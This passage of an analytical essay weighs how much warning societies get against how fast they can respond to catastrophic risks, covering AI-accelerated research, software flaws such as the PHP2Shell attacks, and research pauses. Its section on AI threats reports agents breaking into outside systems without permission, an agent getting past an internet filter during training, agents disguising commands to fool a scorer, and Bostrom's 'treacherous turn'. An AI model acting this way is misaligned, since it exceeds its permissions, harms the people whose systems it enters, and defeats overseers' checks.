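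This calculation assumes that progress depends only on thinking, but researchers also have to wait for experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by requiring ten times as much extra research, a requirement that is still easily met. In a footnote they try a harsher model, in which each tenfold increase in effort adds the same fixed amount to the pace of progress. Ten million times the effort then makes technology grow about 13 times as fast, before accounting for discoveries getting harder. They admit that on this model "the case no longer seems clear".

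A century of progress in a decade would also be an average across fields. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that it could happen with no progress in medicine, if mathematics, computing and similar fields moved fast enough. Such a decade could bring few or no new vaccines.

AI has already caused jumps of this size in a few fields. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) imagined an analyst in about 2015 who assumed that progress would continue at its existing rate. That analyst would have expected accurate predictions of protein structure in the 2070s, but AI achieved them within a few years. AI also identified nearly 400,000 new stable materials, when researchers had been finding about 2,500 a year. Both are striking examples chosen to make a point, and both are predictions by computer. Chemists still have to make the predicted materials, and developing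 a medicine takes much more than knowing a protein's structure.

The evidence from AI companies is mixed. They say that AI does a growing share of their own research, but in September 2026 Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI. Both can be true, because if AI did half of a company's work instantly and the other half took as long as before, the company would only double its pace. The companies are also measuring themselves, and AI research is a favourable case for speedups because most of its experiments run on computers.

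### Which side has more design work to save?

In the invented case from the beginning, people had 15 years of warning and needed 18 years to develop and install a defence, so they were three years late. Suppose that six of those 18 years went on design and analysis, and the rest on trials, factories and installation. AI now makes design and analysis ten times as fast for both sides but speeds up nothing else. The defence then takes 12.6 years. How late it is depends on how much of the weapon's 15 years was design:

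| Design work in the weapon's 15 years | Warning time with AI | Time the defence needs with AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 12.3 years | 12.6 years | 0.3 years late |
| 6 years | 9.6 years | 12.6 years | 3 years late |
| 12 years | 4.2 years | 12.6 years | 8.4 years late |

More generally, if AI makes design k times as fast,

extra years late = (1 − 1/k) × (weapon's design years − defence's design years).

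So AI helps whichever side had more years of design ahead of it, and sometimes that is the defender. Drexler expected a shield against molecular machines to be much harder to design than the machines themselves. If he was right, AI would shorten the delay between the machines and the shield. But many defences need little design and a lot of installation. Engineers already know how to clean the air in a school, for example, so better design would hardly speed up the work.

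Political decisions may be the slowest step. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that an important American meeting on Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results, possibly because the regulator has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. They compare fast technological progress to a twentieth century in which everything still got invented, but people were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day and so had much less time to think about it.

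The slow steps could eventually speed up too. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to design robots that build factories, which could then build more robots, until industrial output doubled every few years or even every few months. These factories could make respirators and air filters very quickly. But the robots would probably come some time after the boom in design, leaving a dangerous interval. Attackers who controlled a government or a large company could also use the same factories.

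### Diseases and heavy weapons

When a new disease appears, defenders depend heavily on slow steps, such as trials and distribution during Covid-19. AI could help much more before an outbreak, when scientists are still looking for a design that works. For a virus as difficult as HIV, faster research could save decades.

Attackers also need time for laboratory work and for finding out how a microbe would spread. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect simulations to replace many experiments in biology. Good simulations would save time for both sides, but regulators would still want vaccines tested on people. Simulations might therefore remove a larger share of the attackers' difficulty than of the defenders' delay.

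Nuclear weapons resemble the first row of the table, because AI can't quickly build the plants needed for a first bomb. Countries that already have nuclear weapons face a different problem. Generous and colleagues describe military planning as depending on two timescales, one for building defences and one for scientific progress, and expect AI to put them out of step. Even modest changes to a warhead usually take ten years. The United States formally began building the first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031, and submarines of this class are supposed to serve until late in the century. If an AI system found a better way to track submarines next year, the navy could not replace its fleet in time.

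Generous and colleagues suggest preparing many different ways to retaliate, so that no single discovery could defeat them all. They admit that this could start a destabilising arms race. Their paper comes from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bomb, and it recommends a larger role for such laboratories. They therefore have a stake in the recommendation, though this doesn't affect the submarine's timetable.

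### Software security as a test

Software offers the best evidence so far because AI is already good at it and both attackers and defenders use AI. Defenders have an advantage in software because a repair costs almost nothing to copy and needs no factory. If they can't keep up there, keeping up will probably be harder in fields where defences have to be manufactured.

Attackers have become faster. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives Google's estimates of the average time between the release of a patch and the first attack on the flaw. The average fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one day in 2024 and about minus seven in 2025. A negative figure means that attacks began, on average, before the patch was available. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* concludes that this now happens routinely.

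AI can't have caused most of this change, because 64 of the 70 days had already been lost by 2024, when AI systems were still poor at finding and attacking flaws on their own. A few flaws that attackers used secretly for months can also pull an average below zero. Medians are less sensitive to such cases, and they have fallen too. According to the *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* by Rapid7, a security company, the median time before a flaw joined the American government's list of exploited flaws fell from 8.5 days to five. Rapid7 also found that attackers used only about 0.8 per cent of the flaws disclosed in 2025.

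Defenders became slower in the same year. Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches found that organisations took a median of 43 days to repair a flaw fully in 2025, up from 32 the year before, SecurityWeek reports. They fully repaired only 26 per cent of the flaws on the government's list, down from 38 per cent. These delays matter because attackers most often got in by exploiting software flaws, which accounted for 31 per cent of breaches, according to the security company Tenable.

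Organisations slowed down even though they were making more repairs. Security Point Break (2026), a security blog, reports from the study that they made 63.7 million repairs in 2025, about 30 per cent more than the year before. But the number of unrepaired flaws on their computers, counting each flaw once for every machine that had it, rose from 296 million to 527 million. Repairs therefore fell from about 17 to 12 per cent of that number.

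AI is now adding to the number of publicly listed software flaws. The Blaze's *A huge vulnerability* (2026) quotes the researcher Jerry Gamblin, who found that the first 100,000 took 18 and a half years to appear. In 2026 the same number appeared in 322 days, about 21 times as fast. This partly helps defenders, since people can't repair a flaw until somebody finds it, but attackers can also use each entry to learn where to look.

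AI can write repairs as well as find flaws. In a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software. They repaired 43 of them, in about 45 minutes each on average. Organisations take 43 days to install a repair, so the time needed to write one is becoming unimportant.

AISI, the British institute that measured the lag of open models, estimated late in 2025 that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling roughly every eight months. It measured length by the time a human expert would need. The large jumps it reported in 2026 suggest that the doubling time has shortened. Even if task length doubles only every eight months, it grows by about 13 per cent while an organisation spends 43 days on a repair, which is tolerable. Over the eight years that a hospital might take to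 replace its equipment, it would grow about 4,000-fold. Nobody knows whether the trend will last eight years, but it could cause serious trouble much sooner.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is the programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites. In August 2026 the security company Calif found critical flaws in it with the help of an AI model. A human researcher chose where to look, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*. The company Wiz also found the flaws independently, according to andmagazine's newsletter article *Part 2*. Head Topics' *AI Accelerates PHP2Shell Exploit Discovery and Defense* claims that one researcher with AI did in a week what had previously taken a specialist team several months. That claim is second-hand and may be exaggerated.

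The defenders had a much earlier warning. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* reports that PHP's maintainers had known of the underlying problem since 2024, but they didn't think it urgent and could not settle on a fix that would keep older programs working. They had one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors to look after software that most of the web depends on.

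Attacks then began before the repair was ready (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*). Amazon's researchers dated the first attempts to four days before the repair, according to TecnoAndroid's *PHP2Shell, CISA conferma attacchi attivi alle falle di PHP*. The details also leaked early, and the maintainers hurried out the repair on 21 October. Security companies judged that the first attempts had failed, but a researcher's decoy server recorded a successful attack that weekend. On Monday 26 October the American cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that attackers were using both flaws. It gave federal agencies until Thursday to protect their systems (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell flaws exploited*).

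Installing the repair was much harder than writing it. Tom's Hardware reports that 73 per cent of PHP installations were running versions too old for official support. People who rented space on a shared server had to wait for its owner to act. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told anyone who couldn't install the repair to switch off their website, a crude countermeasure but one that takes minutes. London's Metropolitan Police and some Dutch government services did so as a precaution.

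The result was much better than these facts suggest. Three weeks later, ITPro reported millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, though earlier ones might still come to light. An attack had to suit the particular version of PHP on each server, which outsiders could not easily discover. Many of the attack programs in circulation came from people who had relied on AI and did not understand why their programs failed. Adapting a laboratory demonstration to millions of different machines therefore slowed the attackers too. It may not slow them next time, because AI is getting better at this sort of work.

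In November another company, Depthfirst, used AI to find another serious flaw in PHP. The Blaze reports that a patch was available and that nobody had yet seen an attack. Two companies had found the October flaws independently, which suggests that good AI tools may tend to find the same flaws. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws, such overlap helps defenders, provided they install the patches.

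### AI systems as the threat

Some people also fear that AI systems themselves might become very capable and pursue aims their developers did not intend. The warning time then depends on how fast AI improves. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described how AI might pass from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A slow transition, which he thought unlikely, would take decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. A fast transition would leave no time to notice a mistake and correct it.

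He reasoned that the speed of improvement equals the effort people and machines put in, divided by how hard further improvement is. While people do the work, the effort grows slowly. Once AI systems do most of it, every improvement increases the effort behind the next one. Progress accelerates if the effort grows faster than the difficulty, and otherwise it slows.

A small change in how long each doubling of AI's ability takes has a large effect over many doublings. Suppose the first doubling takes a year. If each later doubling takes 20 per cent less time than the one before, ten doublings take about four and a half years, and the tenth takes seven weeks. If each takes 20 per cent more time, ten doublings take 26 years, and the tenth takes five years. MacAskill and Moorhouse think there is a roughly even chance that automated AI research would accelerate as in the first case, without any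 increase in computing power.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that the change would be more gradual. He reasoned that before anyone builds an AI system that is excellent at research, somebody will build one that is nearly as good, and people will use it because it is so valuable. He expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Even a four-year doubling would be very fast, since doubling takes more than 20 years at recent growth rates. But people would see AI transforming the economy, and presumably causing accidents, before it could cause the most serious harm.

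Bostrom gave a reason to doubt that gradual progress would bring enough warnings. An AI system with aims its developers would not allow might behave well while it was weak, because bad behaviour would lead them to change it, and act on those aims only once nobody could stop it. He called this the "treacherous turn". If he is right, good behaviour in weaker systems is poor evidence of how stronger ones will behave. But an only moderately clever system might reveal its aims by misbehaving before it was able to hide it.

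### How quickly people noticed the incidents of 2026

Something like this happened in 2026, when AI agents broke into outside computer systems without anyone's permission. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps on their own. In the largest known case, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI noticed unusual activity only on 19 July and disclosed its own part two days later, according to International Business Times UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. So the company running the agents noticed six days after the attack had ended. (Some accounts say that it began on 8 July, which would make the delay longer.)

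Other cases took months to come out. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) gives dates for several of them:

| Incident | When it happened | When somebody reported it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts on a Canadian government website | 28 May and 9 June | 28 September | 16 to 18 weeks |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) | 5 and 10 days from the start |
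| False tip to the Philadelphia police | 18 July | 9 October | 12 weeks |

The research laboratory Transluce, which reported the Canadian attempts, could not say with confidence whose agents were responsible. The false tip came from an Anthropic model and did no harm, because the police website marked it as spam. A company may know of an incident for some time before reporting it, so these delays don't show exactly how long detection took. But the date of the report is what matters to a victim who needs to change passwords or check for missing data.

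In June an OpenAI agent reportedly reached non-public data in the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Denar.mk's *Повеќе од 1.200 AI агенти создадоа тајна соба за разговор*, a Macedonian summary of a Science Focus article, reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese ordered a forensic inquiry into whether other government systems were affected. On 24 September, *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) described further cases that outside researchers had found, including undisclosed attacks on Australian government websites. There were also signs that some of the agents were still active in September, about two months after OpenAI learned of the July attack.

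The number of cases is still uncertain. Two days after Nolan's article, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents. Many of these may turn out to be trivial. California cited at least 80 incidents when it sued OpenAI on 16 November, according to Inc. Russia. OpenAI denies that it neglected safety and says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every large developer has.

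People can respond much faster when somebody is already watching for the problem. During a test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public site that programmers use. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* reports that the package was available for only about an hour but ran on 15 real systems in that time. An hour is very fast for a human response, but it would have been much too slow against a program that copied itself as fast as the Slammer worm.

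On the whole, these incidents fit the gradual view better than the sudden one. Agents with limited abilities misbehaved in ways that people eventually discovered, and the known damage was small compared with what a more capable group might do. OpenAI itself called the July attack a "warning shot". Bostrom's worry also has some support. Investigators from the research groups METR and Redwood found agents disguising their commands in about 7 per cent of the records they reviewed, according to andmagazine. The agents were trying to fool an automated scoring system rather than people, so this was cheating on a test and not yet a treacherous turn. But we know only about the incidents that somebody noticed, so we can't rule out that more capable systems were hiding others.

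The next warning may leave little time to respond. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in September that within six to 12 months a similar group of agents could be capable of taking over the whole internet through a lasting network of hijacked computers. Nobody can test this forecast in advance, and Amodei used it to argue for slower development. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who used to work at Anthropic, expects models to become considerably better at hiding their activity over the same period. At the rate Verizon measured, organisations would in that year fully repair about a quarter of the flaws that attackers were already known to be using.

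Earlier detection would take less work than repairing everything, and it was possible in July. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that OpenAI has conceded that warning signs in the weeks before the attack could have led it to respond sooner.

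## Can societies lengthen the warning or make better use of it?

OpenAI might have gained a few weeks by acting on its own warning signs. Governments and research funders may be able to gain years, because they influence which technologies people develop first. They can fund protection early or delay a dangerous technology. Scientists have also sometimes paused a line of research while they considered the risks.

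### Changing the order of inventions

Nick Bostrom proposed differential technology development in a 2002 paper on human extinction. The policy is to speed up protective technologies and slow dangerous ones so that protection comes first. In biology, for example, he wanted to increase research on vaccines, drugs and sensors, and to delay biological weapons as long as possible. The policy therefore lengthens the warning time and shortens the response time.

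The idea is much older than the name. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg describes how the followers of Mo Zi, a philosopher in China's Warring States period, taught cities to withstand attack, hoping to make aggressive war impractical. It didn't work for long, since the state of Qin had conquered all its rivals by 221 BC.

*Differential technology development*, by Sandbrink, Hobbs, Sandberg and colleagues, recommends the policy to research funders and regulators, especially for synthetic biology and AI. It includes low-risk substitutes as well as defences, and its precedent is low-emission energy. Solar panels can make a coal-fired power station unnecessary, though they do nothing to clean its smoke. Germany began paying high fixed prices for solar electricity in 2000, long before it could compete with coal. Other governments followed, factories grew, and the price of panels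 fell by about 90 per cent in the 2010s. So governments can bring a technology forward by paying for it early. But the dangerous technology remained in use, and the world burned more coal in 2024 than in any previous year.

In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues mainly for developing defences faster. He calls his version of this approach defensive acceleration. His examples include clean indoor air, secure software and vaccines that any modern hospital could make from public instructions. He also wants people to control these defences locally, because a powerful government or company may itself be the source of the danger.

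He imagines an outbreak in 2042. Air filters already slow the virus, and pocket testers can detect it a day after scientists read its genome. About 60 per cent of people follow their testers' prompts to wear masks or stay at home. That is enough for each patient to infect fewer than one other person on average, so the outbreak ends within two months. The figures are invented, but general-purpose defences could work this way.

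Buterin doubts that slowing technology can work for ever, because it delays large benefits and lets whoever cheats get ahead. But the objection he found most compelling was that defences might take half a century to build, while very powerful AI could be only a few years away. He therefore considered making equipment owners legally liable if an AI system hijacks their equipment and causes a catastrophe. This would give laboratories and hospitals a strong reason to secure their computers.

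If that were not enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. To make this possible, industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies approved them every week. He thinks that a year of emergency effort could "easily be worth a hundred years of work under conditions of complacency". The Covid-19 vaccines give his view some support, though they were developed about four times faster than the previous record, not a hundred times.

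### Can anyone separate useful research from harmful research?

Von Neumann thought they could not. Clancy quotes a 1955 passage in which von Neumann wrote that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". He expected any such separation to break down within about a decade. Technologies also depend on one another, so he thought people could permanently suppress the harmful ones only by giving up technological progress altogether.

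This describes some fields well. An AI system that finds software flaws for a defender will find them equally well for a criminal. But an air filter can't be used to start an epidemic. Useful and harmful work are hardest to separate in basic science, and often much easier near the finished product. For instance, chemists can go on making mirror-image molecules without making mirror bacteria.

The separation can also be temporary if the aim is only to have the defence first. Clancy replies that von Neumann seems to have thought a separation of several years was feasible, and that several years could be quite valuable if AI is about to transform society. However, a ban on studying a virus would gain nothing if it delayed the vaccine as much as the weapon.

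### Would faster science help?

Some economists think that speeding up all technology may be safer than trying to separate the safe kinds from the dangerous ones. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* makes this case with a model of economic growth. In the model, as people become richer, extra consumption adds less to their happiness and they have more to lose by dying, so they spend a larger share of their income on safety. The yearly risk of catastrophe rises at first, because a larger economy can do more damage, and falls once safety spending catches up. Aschenbrenner calls the dangerous stage a "time of perils". Faster growth makes this period more dangerous at first but also shorter.

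Suppose a society already has dangerous weapons and will pay for full protection once it is four times as rich. With growth of 2 per cent a year, this takes 70 years. If the risk of catastrophe is 0.1 per cent a year, the total risk over that period is about 7 per cent. With growth of 4 per cent, it takes 35 years, so even if the yearly risk rises to 0.15 per cent, the total falls to about 5 per cent. The faster growth would increase the total risk only if it more than doubled the yearly risk.

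This works for dangers that come from living with a technology, such as the chance of nuclear war in any given year. Other dangers come from taking a new step, such as running an experiment that nobody has tried. A society that moves faster still has to take the same steps, and may take them less carefully. If every doubling of wealth brought a 2 per cent chance of an unrecoverable accident, the two doublings in the example would bring a total risk of about 4 per cent at either speed.

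*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), a later version of the work, concludes that acceleration typically raises the total risk only if policy fails very badly or if acceleration itself adds directly to the danger. The summary of a newer version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), points out that stagnation is not safe if a dangerous technology already exists, and that the growth rate with the least risk "may easily be high".

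The result depends on how well safety spending works. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives the later model's formula for risk as

yearly risk = m × C^ε × x^β,

where C is consumption, x is the share of output that people do not give up for safety, and m is a constant. The exponent ε measures how much consumption adds to the risk, and β how much sacrifice reduces it. Suppose ε is 1, consumption grows tenfold and people give up half of their output. If β is 4, the risk falls to about 0.6 times its original level. If β is 2, it rises to 2.5 times that level. Nobody has measured these exponents for the dangers that matter most. Aschenbrenner himself warned that catastrophe might be unavoidable if growth adds enough to the risk and research soon brings diminishing returns.

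People also have to choose to buy safety. In the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one reader objects that fear of conquest can drive spending on dangerous weapons however rich a country is. This seems right, since the Soviet Union and the United States built most of their warheads while their citizens were becoming richer. Despite its wealth, the United States also did not refill its respirator stockpile after 2009.

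### What would a year without science cost?

Clancy estimates whether people would be better off if science stopped for one year. He expects a period in which small groups can engineer pandemics, and a year's pause would delay its start by a year. But a year of science raises later incomes by about 0.25 per cent and, on his assumptions, adds about ten weeks to the average life.

He begins with a parent whose child will be born just as the dangerous period starts. If science does not pause, the child spends one more year with an added chance d of dying. The child's death would also mean that the grandchild is never born, so if a lifetime is worth U, the cost is 2dU. The benefit goes to the grandchild, whose life is worth about 0.125 per cent more because of higher income and 0.261 per cent more because of better health. The two sides balance when

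2dU = (0.125% + 0.261%) × U,

which makes d about 0.19 per cent. This is close to the 0.15 per cent that Clancy's full model gives. More realistic assumptions about health lower that figure to 0.13 per cent.

He compared this with forecasts from a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters and specialists debated the risks. He had to make many assumptions to turn their answers into yearly figures, and only 14 of the specialists worked on biosecurity.

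| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous period begins | about 2038 | about 2037 |
| Added chance of dying, per person per year | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Chance of human extinction per year | 0.00016% | 0.023% |
| A pause is better if the future is worth more than | 19,000 to 91,000 years of today's world | 95 to 470 years of today's world |

The specialists' estimate is like an extra pandemic every two or three years, each as deadly as Covid-19 was in 2021. But the estimate is only about a quarter of the break-even level, so on its own it would favour continuing with science.

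Extinction can reverse the result because it also prevents all later generations from existing. How bad extinction would be therefore depends on the value of the future, which Clancy measures in years of the present world's wellbeing. The pause is preferable if the future is worth more than about 500 such years under the specialists' forecasts, or tens of thousands under the superforecasters'.

Clancy gives the superforecasters a three in four chance of being right. One of his reasons is that people who worried more about AI also gave higher odds of disasters such as asteroid impacts, which suggests general pessimism. He also thinks the necessary discoveries may already have been made, and that faster science may bring the solutions sooner. Overall, he puts the chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk at about 6 per cent. He admits that even this chance could outweigh the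 benefits if the loss were large enough. He recommends speeding up science and reducing its dangers as separate aims, with exceptions for unusually risky research.

Newer forecasts suggest the danger may have come sooner. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, published a survey of 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters. The median specialist put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent a year, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most of the specialists did not expect that before 2030, but tests suggested that AI had already done so. The specialists also thought that compulsory screening of DNA orders and better safeguards on AI models could bring the risk back to 0.4 per cent. These figures don't fit directly into Clancy's model, because 100,000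 deaths is about a hundredth of the toll of Covid-19 in 2021.

### The Asilomar pause

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might spread disease or resistance to antibiotics. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with rules that required stricter precautions for riskier work.

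The pause lasted about seven months and led to a defence. The scientists at Asilomar agreed that some experiments should wait for bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, developed such a strain, and the US National Institutes of Health approved it in 1976. The work took much longer than people at the meeting expected, but the riskier experiments waited for it. The danger later proved smaller than Berg's group had feared, and the American government began to relax its rules within a few years.

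Conditions for the pause were unusually favourable. Few laboratories could do the work, most of them depended on public money, and nobody yet had a product to sell. The people asking for the pause would themselves have to stop work. Research on mirror bacteria is similar in most of these ways, which may be why scientists have been willing to hold back. But the organisers of Asilomar left biological weapons off the agenda while the Soviet Union was secretly expanding its biological weapons programme.

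### The AI pauses of 2026

The AI pauses of 2026 were shorter and involved far fewer organisations. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic also paused some riskier training for several weeks. Each company made its own decision to pause, and its rivals were free to continue.

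OpenAI used the time to strengthen its controls, but not enough. On 20 September, about three weeks after the largest run restarted, an agent in training got past a filter on its internet connection and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI then announced a wider pause. This time it set no end date and said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

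In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei asked AI companies to coordinate the pace of progress and to let outside evaluators work inside them. His company, Anthropic, promised to admit evaluators, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Admitting evaluators lets outsiders see more of what the companies are doing, but it does not slow the companies down. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

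According to the economist Li Gan, Amodei argued that slower progress could give safety research "a year or two" more. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models whether that would be enough. The model covers the period from when AI can do all software engineering to when it outperforms leading human experts at almost everything, which would last 18 months at full speed. Gan takes most of his figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, whose example gives a 75 per cent chance that people permanently lose control of AI during that period.

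Suppose a regulator limits the risk to about 1 per cent a month. Without further safety research, the final model's risk would be about 57 times the limit, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. If a company put all its computing power into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total. An extra year would give the company 30 months, which leaves time to develop the models as well. But if safety research were only half as productive as Gan assumes, the halvings would take 34 months, and the extra year would not be enough. Nobody knows how productive safety research is, so these figures are only an illustration.

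Delay alone can make matters worse. If a company stopped improving its models but did no safety research, the models already in use would go on creating risk every month, and the next step would be as dangerous as before. One of the AI Futures Project's options is a pause in which all computing power serves customers. In Gan's model, this would not make anyone safer. The 1 per cent limit is not very strict, since a company that stayed at it for 30 months would have about a 26 per cent chance of causing the catastrophe.

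### Rivals, enforcement and lost benefits

A company or country that pauses alone may lose its lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Amodei's second year would therefore require the rival to slow down too.

Barnett and Scher want an international halt for this reason, which they think might have to last for decades, until researchers could show that continuing was safe. They admit that a halt would be difficult to carry out and would delay the benefits of AI. Their first step is an "off switch", the laws, institutions and equipment that governments would need to stop dangerous AI work if they later decided to. Building one early makes sense even for people who oppose a halt now, because inspectors and controlled chips also take years to put in place.

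Enforcement would be easiest while advanced AI needs large, hard-to-hide data centres full of specialised chips. It would get harder if developers learned to do the same work with fewer chips. Buterin also points out that governments usually exempt their own armed forces from safety rules, and he thinks armed forces are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

The benefits lost to a pause depend on how much it covers. Stopping all science for a year would deprive later generations of the income and the ten weeks of life in Clancy's estimate, while a ban on mirror bacteria would sacrifice very little. Under Gan's main policy, development resumes after the safety research is done, and AI customers lose about 13 per cent of the value they would otherwise receive over five years. Most would probably accept that loss, because the policy would cut the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 8 per cent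 if his assumptions held.

### Using the time

Money for protection often arrives after the damage. Clancy notes that funding for the American institute that studies infectious diseases rose sharply in the 1980s, in response to AIDS, and again in the 2000s, when the government feared bioterrorism. That fear also led the government to pay for a safer smallpox vaccine, although smallpox had disappeared and no ordinary customer wanted one. The vaccine also works against mpox, a related disease, so it was already approved when mpox spread globally in 2022. But the government had let its doses expire, and a stockpile that once held about 20 million had roughly 2,400 left.

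Private investors can help fund defences that are already useful. 80,000 Hours, which interviewed Buterin for its podcast, reports that his essay inspired the company Entrepreneur First to start a programme for new businesses. A business that sells air monitors or security software can earn money before any disaster happens, but governments or charities still have to pay for vaccines against diseases that don't yet exist.

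Somebody also has to be responsible for acting on a warning. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* quotes Robert Kennedy's view that American leaders would have chosen a much riskier course in the Cuban missile crisis if they had had only 24 hours to decide instead of 13 days. In a fast-moving epidemic or cyberattack, officials may have less than a day, so they need to agree beforehand who has the authority to close a network or release a stockpile.

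Defence against asteroids has all of these things. In 2016 the American space agency, NASA, set up an office to coordinate it, with public money and no customers. In September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that was no threat to Earth, and shortened its orbit around a larger asteroid by about half an hour. So engineers already know that the method can work, though nobody has needed it yet. The problem is easier than most in this subject, because an asteroid can't adapt to the defence. Even so, Congress told NASA in 2005 to find 90 per cent of the nearby asteroids at least 140 metres across by the end of 2020, and five years after that deadline NASA had found fewer than half.
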